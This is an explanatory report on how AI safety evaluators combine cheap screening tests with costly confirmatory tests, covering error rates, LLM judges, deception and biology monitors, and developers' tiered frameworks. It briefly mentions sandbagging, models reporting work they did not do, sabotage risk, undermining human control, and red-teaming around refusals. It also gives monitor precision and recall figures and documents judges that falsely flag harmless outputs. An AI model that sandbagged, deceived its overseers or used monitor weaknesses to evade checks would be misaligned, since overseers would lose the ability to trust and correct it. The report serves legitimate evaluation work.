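# Screening Tests and Confirmatory Tests in AI Safety Evaluation

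## What are screening and confirmatory tests, and why does AI safety use both?

A screening test is a cheap, fast test that shows only whether a case needs a closer look. A confirmatory test is slower and costs more, ideally works on a different principle, and is meant to give a result firm enough to support a conclusion. Medicine and forensic science have used the two in sequence for decades. A forensic chemist identifying a dark stain may start with the Kastle–Meyer test, a colour reaction that shows either that the stain is not blood or that it probably is. Further chemical tests are needed to prove that it is blood.

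Forensic scientists call the quick first test presumptive, and the word fits medical screening too. *A Dictionary of Epidemiology* (2001), quoted in the lecture notes *screening test characteristics and basic requirements*, defines screening as the "presumptive identification" of unrecognised disease and states that a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic".

AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. They also check whether a model has given harmful instructions or worked against its user anywhere in a day's conversations. In both cases, they usually run automated tests first, and specialists then examine a small part of the material.

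### Which tests do which job

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of testing whether a model could assist with weapons or cyberattacks. Automated assessments give the model multiple-choice questions, open-ended prompts or multi-step tasks. One such assessment, the VCT, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote to test the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without access to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean the gain in human capability that access brings.

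Automated assessments mostly serve as screening tests, and red-teaming and uplift trials mostly serve as confirmatory tests. But a test is classified by how it is used, not by which method it uses. Medical researchers take the same approach. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a standard for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a test's role as its position relative to other tests for the same condition, and lists triage as one such role.

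Red-teaming can serve as either a screening test or a confirmatory test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as something people or automated systems can do. Automated red-teaming uses AI systems to search for inputs that make a model behave badly, and it can try far more inputs than a human team can. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes having simulated users continuously probe a deployed system and human experts investigate the signals this flags.

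Much of the automated work depends on an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's output. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, lists scale and consistency from one model to the next as advantages of automated grading. The judge still needs a standard to apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which a panel of domain experts defines what good work looks like and calibrates the judge, which then assesses new material without the experts.

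### Why laboratories test cheaply first

The plainest reason for using both is that confirmatory tests take more time and resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice from an industry body of AI developers, says that a comparison using mostly automated benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks) takes days. Closer work on a model that may be near a dangerous level takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings call for more experts. The report calls uplift studies "extremely resource intensive" and expresses doubt that running one on every model would be feasible or even insightful. A developer also has many more model versions than products. Training produces a series of intermediate snapshots, and each further round can change what the model can do, so an uplift trial on every version would finish long after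 that version was relevant.

Transcripts are hard to review because there are so many of them. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported on an AI monitor that OpenAI uses to review its own coding agents' sessions after they end. The monitor sends only the suspicious cases to people. If a company had ten million transcripts and a person needed ten minutes to read each one, reading them all would take more than 800 people working full-time for a year.

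There is also a legal reason to use both. Under EU law, a regulator's demands must not burden a company more than their purpose requires. Starting from this principle, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that evaluators begin with static prompts or simple multiple-choice tests, and move to harder and more realistic evaluations when the early results are unclear, worrying, or too close to the top of the scale to be informative.

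Evaluators use expensive confirmatory tests mainly because cheap screening tests bear so little resemblance to the danger. A model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Answering questions about virology is also different from helping an untrained person through weeks of laboratory work. A trial in which untrained people attempt the task is closer to the real situation, though it still has to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps.

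### How to count a test's errors

Four numbers describe how a test performs, and Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts (2023), in *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures for Screening*, give the medical versions. Put in terms of AI safety, they are:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of truly dangerous cases that the test flags.
- **Specificity:** the share of truly harmless cases that the test passes.
- **Positive predictive value:** the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous.
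- **Negative predictive value:** the share of passed cases that are truly harmless.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test correctly classifies cases that are truly dangerous or truly safe. A reviewer with a flagged transcript needs to know how likely the test result is to be correct, which is given by the predictive values. Converting between the two pairs requires a fifth number, the base rate, which is the share of all tested cases that are truly dangerous.

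Suppose a screen with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are harmful. The screen flags 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts, or 495. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is about 15%.

The general formula follows the same steps:

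positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Nothing is wrong with the screen in this example. Harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. If the base rate changes and the screen stays exactly as it was, the value of a flag changes a great deal:

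| Base rate | Harmful transcripts in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Most of a test's flags can be wrong even if it is 90% sensitive and 95% specific, when what it looks for is rare. People tend to expect most flags to be right, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict misconduct by AI models, illustrates it with 100 queries, 8 of them malicious. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags about 7 of the 8 and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 92.

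*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses the likelihood ratio to work out how good a screen must be. The ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (1 − specificity). At a base rate of 1%, at least half of flags are correct only if the ratio is 99 or more. The screen in the example has a ratio of 90/5, or 18. To reach 99 with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.1%. The bound applies to any method that sorts cases into two groups, including human judgement.

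The figures in the example are realistic. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions. The best detector, an LLM judge, had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. In a test set where 8.1% of the cases were bad, about 60% of its flags were right. At a base rate of 1%, only about 15% would be right, almost the same as in the example.

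Developers can shift the balance between misses and false alarms, but they can seldom eliminate one without increasing the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many language models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was moderate (−0.54), and some models were worse than others on both measures.

Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing which cases are truly dangerous. Researchers count a test's errors against a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the truth. Bossuyt and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for an error-free reference standard, and AI safety rarely has one. For transcripts, the reference standard is often the verdict of careful human readers, who can disagree about what counts as harmful. Bossuyt and colleagues also stress that sensitivity and specificity vary from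 setting to setting, depending on how the cases appear and which tests they have already been through. A screen that catches 90% of blatant misconduct may catch much less of the subtle kind.

### Screening outputs and screening models

The worked example is about screening transcripts, and it does not apply directly to screening whole models. Both kinds of screening use the same terms, so it is easy to cite an error rate from one in an argument about the other.

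A developer that screens outputs has many cases, so it can have experts label a sample and count how often the screen was wrong. Even a weak signal can be useful for screening. OpenAI has described using AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour. That difference is far too small to establish that any single conversation contains a breach, but it helps the company choose which conversations to examine.

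A developer screens models to find out whether they have reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are required. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published policies, which had such thresholds in common, among other elements. A high score on a capability test is worrying, so a flag means that the model succeeded.

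Here there are few cases to learn from. Suppose a screen has been used on three models that were truly dangerous and has flagged all three. A screen with a true sensitivity of only 37% would do this about one time in twenty, so the result is weak evidence that the screen is reliable. Adding questions does not help, because the 322 questions of the VCT can measure one model's score quite precisely but still provide only one case. The base rate is also unsettled, since each generation of models is more capable than the last. The reference standard is weaker than it is for transcripts, because no one can wait for an attack to check a verdict of "could enable an attack".

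Evaluators therefore mostly argue from a test's design rather than its track record. Mougan and colleagues do this for HonestCyberEval, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The test gives the model the segments of code that contain the planted flaws, which no real attacker would get. They call it a "screening evaluation" because a model that fails even with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, while success is only weak evidence of risk. In terms of error rates, the test should have high sensitivity and low specificity. That expectation is sensible, but nobody has measured these rates across a population of dangerous and harmless models.

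### A negative result is presumptive too

Both flags and passes from a screening test are provisional. In the worked example, the screen passes 9,415 transcripts, 10 of which are harmful. Its negative predictive value is 99.9%, but a screen that flagged nothing would score 99%. Reviewers who open only the flagged transcripts will never see the 10 harmful ones that passed.

For AI models, a low score is even harder to interpret, because it may reflect the tester's effort rather than the model's limits. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out all that a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, relays an observation by the evaluator Apollo Research that models that fail a plain test without tools often succeed with better elicitation. It also cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation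 mattered much more than differences between model versions. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may fail with today's tools and succeed with tools released later. A model may also refuse a question it could have answered, or deliberately perform below its ability, a behavior known as sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.

Mougan and colleagues therefore count the failure as evidence of low risk only if it is convincing and unambiguous. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that finding no risk through red-teaming does not imply that the risk is low, especially if the red team had little access or time.

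A negative screen is often the last test a model gets. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip the fuller assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, and the early screening serves as the evidence of lower risk. This seems reasonable for a model far behind others that experts have already examined, but less so as a model approaches a capability threshold, where a modest error in the screen could hide the capability the developer is looking for. The Forum also notes that an unexpectedly low score can be grounds for more thorough testing, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

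## How do developers and regulators arrange the tiers?

Developers mostly write their own rules on whether they may stop testing after a negative screen. The leading AI companies publish these rules as safety frameworks, which set out capability thresholds, the tests for them, and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. The companies revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023. Laws in the EU and California now affect these documents too, and OpenAI wrote a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with them.

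The frameworks differ in what their cheap first tests measure, and therefore in what a negative result means.

### From comparison to simulation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the industry's methods into three kinds. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed, mostly on benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is also safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability, such as practical laboratory skill, that experts believe an attacker cannot succeed without. In a threat simulation assessment, such as an uplift trial with novices, people or models attempt a safe version of a large part of the attack.

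In principle, a developer moves to the next kind of evaluation only when the easier one cannot settle the question. If a comparison is not enough, the developer looks for a bottleneck that the model cannot remove. If no bottleneck is left, the developer may simulate the threat, or it may add safeguards as a precaution without running a simulation to confirm the positive result.

The Forum notes that, in practice, developers may run the assessments in parallel, or run an uplift trial out of sequence to check that a supposed bottleneck really is one. This check is useful because a negative result on a bottleneck assessment depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. A model that fails at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

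### Screening for the dangerous ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any field needs safeguards before release or, for self-improvement, tighter security. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

Every covered model first takes what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. (The general term in this report is alert threshold.) The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can then do one of three things:

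- It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed it. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organisation.

The group doesn't have to run an in-depth evaluation after any particular screening score. It can treat a positive screen as enough reason to apply safeguards and a negative one as enough reason to stop testing. But people review every negative result, along with any observations that affect its interpretation, before the group accepts it.

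OpenAI explains the arrangement by the pace of its releases. It wants tests that keep up with frequent new models, and "periodic deeper dives" to validate those tests. A deep dive therefore checks the screen as well as the model. To find out how often the screen misses something, OpenAI would have to run deep dives on some models that had passed it, which the procedure allows but does not require.

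OpenAI also wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", which are other names for high positive predictive value and high sensitivity. OpenAI gives no figure for either, which is understandable because there have been so few truly dangerous models to test against. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to avoid low scores caused by weak elicitation. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

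### Screening for change

A cheaper kind of screen checks only whether a model has improved much since the last thorough assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) worked this way. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields. Effective compute expresses better performance as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it.
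- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these by the calendar because it had no better measure.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary".

Anthropic compared each new version with the last model it had fully assessed, so the screen counted increases that built up over several small steps. Suppose each version has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth version after the assessed model would have about 5.1 times that model's effective compute, which is past the fourfold mark. If each version were compared only with its immediate predecessor, none would ever reach that mark.

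The comprehensive assessment had four parts. Anthropic had to map the plausible routes to harm, run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not bring out those skills, and forecast how results might change before the next round. It aimed to finish within about a month. If it could not show that the model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, then check whether the model also needed the next level of safeguards.

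Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also screens for change, but only after a model's first release. Before that release, a new frontier model gets a critical capability assessment regardless of what a screening test might show. Google can make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance accepts the risk.

For later versions of a model, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment" after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. Staff consider the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google runs a new critical capability assessment only if the model has meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To judge whether it could, Google may run light-weight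 versions of its "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threats. The full versions are central to the critical capability assessment, so the two tiers partly use the same tests at different depths.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds to catch a model that might cross a capability threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to being dangerous, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is a fair response to a false alarm, but a mistake in the closer assessment would then also weaken the next alert.

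### Screening for general ability

The first tier of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, tests general abilities rather than dangerous ones. Microsoft runs benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, advanced software engineering, and planning with tools, and calls the results leading indicators. It runs them during and after initial training, again after post-training and before release, and then at least every six months. Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment.

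Microsoft's deeper assessment involves adversarial testing, a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and a review of the wider context, such as how much the model adds to tools people already have. The company then rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. It tracks five capabilities but has not yet defined these levels for two of them, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

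Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early signal for now, but intends to move towards screening for dangerous abilities directly. General benchmarks probably work well for a model whose skills have all improved together, but they are less suited to a model with modest general scores and unusual strength in one dangerous field. Microsoft partly addresses this by also screening models that it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. But a developer can teach a model a narrow skill with much less computation than that.

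METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leaders, combines general and specific screens. A developer that adopts it may rely on low-cost testing as long as its models score below set thresholds on both general benchmarks and benchmarks closer to the dangers, and have had no special training on biological or chemical data. If any of these conditions fails, the stricter rules apply at once.

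METR leaves the cutoff scores blank but lists existing results to help developers choose them. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for instance, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR wants cutoffs set low, well below both scores in this case, because simple benchmarks only approximate risky abilities.

In METR's example, "behind the frontier" means behind the leading models of early 2024. Microsoft's reference point moves because the company picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. A moving reference point keeps the screen informative as models improve, but being well behind the frontier is reassuring only if the frontier models are safe. OpenAI has already treated some of its models as over a capability threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it. A model one generation behind those could be over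 the threshold too. A fixed reference point avoids this problem, but it eventually sends almost every new model to the second tier.

### What Anthropic put in place of its two steps

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Under version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, as well as models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It describes the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

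Between reports, Anthropic still publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or of automated AI research. The first condition resembles the old "notably more capable" standard, but without the fourfold rule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

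The old approach had become hard to apply partly because its negative results were getting harder to establish. For the threshold on automated AI research, the 2025 policy had a rule-out evaluation, a test that counts as evidence of safety only when the model fails it. If a model could not independently carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

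Anthropic explains the rewrite mainly in terms of competition, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

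The next Risk Report must now cover a released model even if a screen found little change, though it may cover similar models as a group. But outsiders no longer have a numerical rule for checking whether Anthropic should have tested more.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act screens for these models with a test that takes very little effort to apply. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) is one of them. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, expected the obligations to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years, and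 asked for a fast way for companies to contest the presumption.

Companies that sign the code agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. These evaluations need not meet the code's detailed standards for model evaluations. Companies choose the trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model, and must justify their choices. If the results warrant it, the company must assess the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

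The company must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market, whatever the lighter tests show. The company identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply, so it may not have to repeat everything for a small update.

A full assessment does not always require the most expensive methods. The code's opening principles call for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a company can "conclusively" rule out the risk with less advanced ones. A company could therefore still skip an uplift trial after a strong negative screening result. "Conclusively" is a high standard, but the principle does not specify what evidence would meet it.

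### Tiers for outputs

The frameworks deal mainly with whole models, but Anthropic has also described tiers for checking outputs. In non-binding plans from October 2024, it suggested that a small, fast model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis, and that people would handle borderline cases. The second check can start automatically within moments of a flag, without the meeting that usually follows a flag on a whole model.

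### Comparing the procedures

The table sets the procedures side by side.

| Procedure | What leads to the second tier | Can a negative screen end the matter? | Who decides | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | Yes, if the group agrees | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Not fixed; a judgement on all the evidence |
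| Google, 2026 | First release; later, an improvement that could undermine earlier conclusions | Only for later versions | Internal governance, with no named body | Mainly whether the model has reached a threshold |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Frontier-level scores on general benchmarks | Yes, until the next screen | Executive officers or their delegates | A case that the remaining risk is low or medium |
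| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, six months, or the officer's discretion | Yes, until the next trigger | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | That the model is unlikely to reach a threshold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The reporting schedule, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | No, for released models | The same two people; sometimes also the board and a trust | Reasons why the benefits justify the risk |
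| METR template | Any one of three conditions fails | Yes, while all three hold | A committee and an outside organisation | That the model robustly lacks the ability |
| European Commission code | Worrying light tests, and always before market release | No, before market release | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | That the risk is acceptable |

When a procedure lets a negative screen end the evaluation, the result holds only for a limited time. Microsoft screens again at least every six months, and Anthropic's 2025 policy had a six-month trigger for retesting. A fixed interval is crude, but it allows for tools and techniques that appear after a test. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, but the company lengthened the interval after finding that the schedule pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. In the same review,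 Anthropic reported that one round had finished three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

The companies also make the final decision themselves. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a committee of the board oversees its decisions. Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews without saying who makes the final decision. Anthropic now requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public version. The reviewers can publish their disagreement,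 but they cannot block a release. Only METR's template gives an outside organisation a share in deciding which capabilities the tests have ruled out.

Developers also differ in whether screening results reach senior people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the results for every covered model, including negative ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a report to the chief executive only after a comprehensive assessment, so the people best placed to question a mistaken preliminary assessment might never have seen it.

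### Showing danger or showing its absence

The last column of the table matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts agree that a score of 60 on some test marks the dangerous level, and a model scores 55 with a margin of error of 8 points, so its true score could be anywhere from 47 to 63. Given this result, a developer that requires proof of danger before adding safeguards would not add them, but one that requires proof of safety before leaving them off would add them.

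These are rule-in and rule-out burdens, and they suit different tests. As with HonestCyberEval, a model's failure can be much stronger evidence than its success. OpenAI similarly says that some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Such tests suit a rule-out burden, because under a rule-in burden a model could succeed at every one and the developer would still have no proof of danger.

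The burden of proof also affects who bears the consequences of a bad test. If a developer has to prove safety, inconclusive results force it to add safeguards that may be unnecessary. These are expensive and inconvenient, so the developer has a reason to build better tests. It can carry on as before after inconclusive results if someone has to prove danger instead.

The main argument against a rule-out burden is that developers may have to keep safeguards on harmless models for a long time. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that there could be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. The safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work, such as a biologist's questions about a pathogen. A rule-out burden still seems reasonable for the most severe dangers, because a developer can lift an unnecessary safeguard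 later but cannot undo an attack.

Written commitments vary more than OpenAI's recent practice might suggest. METR's template and Anthropic's 2025 policy plainly require the developer to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the matter to judgement. Google deems a model acceptable if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no threshold, but does not specify how strong the indication must be. One of Google's thresholds is itself defined by a failure to rule out danger. A model reaches it when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

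Even a strict requirement to rule out dangerous capabilities may apply only to models that reach the second tier. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to show in the comprehensive assessment that a model lacked such capabilities, but a model reached that assessment only if there was evidence of a large improvement, if six months had passed, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer decided it was needed. METR's template is stricter here, because a developer must keep showing that its models fall below every capability threshold to keep them in the first tier.

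## How accurate are the cheap automated screens?

Researchers have published many comparisons between human readers and AI judges that label single outputs, and in several of them the judges' false alarms far outnumber their misses. Comparisons for automated auditing tools are few and small, and some cover only transcripts that the tool had already flagged. No similar error counts exist for capability benchmarks, so evaluators have to judge their accuracy from known faults in the tests.

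### Classifiers and LLM judges

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It is fast and usually gives a score, so the developer can choose the cutoff. An LLM judge receives the text with written instructions (a rubric) and returns a label or score, often with reasons. A developer can rewrite a rubric in minutes but has to retrain a classifier. Many safety judges fall in between these two types because they are language models fine-tuned to give one kind of verdict.

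To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same outputs and count the disagreements. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases where the two match, but this is misleading when most cases are harmless. Many papers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

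A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which an automated judge matched the author's labels for safety risk in 72% of cases. Always answering "no risk" would have matched 80%. Kappa was only 0.14, and the judge matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk. One person wrote both the test items and the labels, so the pilot reveals little about judges in general, but it is a good reason to distrust an agreement rate reported on its own.

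Larger checks mostly show the opposite error, in which safe outputs are flagged as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 outputs. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a lawful alternative, and the judge had reacted to the topic. In this test set, where more than a third of outputs were unsafe, 81% of flags were right. If only 1% of outputs were unsafe, about 7% of flags would be right at the same error rates.

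The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) made the same kind of error. The paper studied AI agents that store memories of earlier tasks, and a human annotator checked the judge on 855 pairs of responses, one written with the memory and one without. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. Even with the same judge and tasks, an error rate measured on one kind of response was badly wrong for a closely related kind.

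OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for three of the company's own monitors. One monitor checks for deception, such as a model reporting work it has not done, by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On an internal set of conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision (positive predictive value) at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%. At those rates, for every 100 deceptive conversations in the set, the monitor misses 16 and wrongly flags about 20 that are not deceptive.

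The precision figure holds only where deception is as common as it was in that set, and OpenAI did not say how common that was. If half the conversations had been deceptive, the two figures would imply that the monitor flags about 20% of honest ones. But in conversations representative of real use, it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5's responses, so the deceptive share of the set cannot have been close to half unless its honest conversations were unusually difficult for the monitor.

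The other two monitors work in sequence to block dangerous biology content. A fast classifier first flags conversations about biology, with a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. A reasoning model then checks whether the content would give dangerous help, with a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI tested this second monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed, so it probably misses less in ordinary traffic. Separately, outside testers looked for ways around GPT-5's refusals on biological weapons, and OpenAI reviewed 60 of their apparent successes. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors.

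OpenAI says it tuned these two monitors for high recall and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless use. The last column of the table shows the effect of that choice.

| Screen | Sensitivity | Share of flags that were right | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 98% | 81% | 14 |
| Judge in *Remembering More, Risking More*, responses without memory | 95% | 69% | 9 |
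| The same judge, responses with memory | 99% | 61% | 56 |
| OpenAI's deception monitor | 84% | 81% | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's biology topic classifier | 96% | 74% | 9 |
| OpenAI's biology reasoning monitor, difficult cases | 84% | 65% | 3 |

The last two columns depend on the mix of cases as well as on the screen. Harmful outputs are much rarer in real use, so there would be more false alarms for each miss.

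These judges usually err by raising false alarms, but some more often miss violations. *UDHRBench* (2026) had several language models judge whether responses respected human rights. Three of them (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar was the worst, with about 14 misses for every false alarm with one prompt and 20 with another. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut the ratio to about five. The balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a developer can't assume that a new judge will err on the side of caution. One judge also had a safety filter that often refused to assess the bad responses. A pipeline that drops those cases or counts them as passes will miss violations it is meant to catch.

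### How good are the human labels?

All of these figures treat the human label as correct. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested that assumption by having three people and two LLM judges rate the severity of the same 80 examples on a five-point scale. When they rated a model's reasoning, two people gave the same score 81% of the time, and a judge and a person 85% of the time. A judge can't match everyone when people disagree, so some of its apparent errors are really disagreements about what counts as harmful.

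Automated judges are sometimes more accurate than the people used to check them. OpenAI used a grader with web access to look for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify factual errors correctly more often than the people did. That is plausible for factual claims, which a search can settle, but it is harder to establish for judgments of harmfulness because there is no answer to look up.

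### Style and unfamiliar material

A judge can also agree well with people for poor reasons. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that features with no bearing on safety changed judges' preferences between two answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recounts that, in those tests, an apology at the start of an answer shifted preferences by up to 98%. Neither larger models nor judges that agreed more with people were necessarily more resistant to such features. Choosing a panel of judges with this weakness in mind reduced it but did not remove it. A developer that has only measured agreement with people therefore doesn't know how well the judge will work when a new model writes in a different style.

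*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on the unusual text that red-teaming produces. The researchers used five methods to try to get four open models to answer harmful requests. They kept the outputs that one automated judge marked as harmful and had people label 6,642 of them. Four other safety judges then did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, on a subset of these outputs, half of which people had labeled harmful and half harmless.

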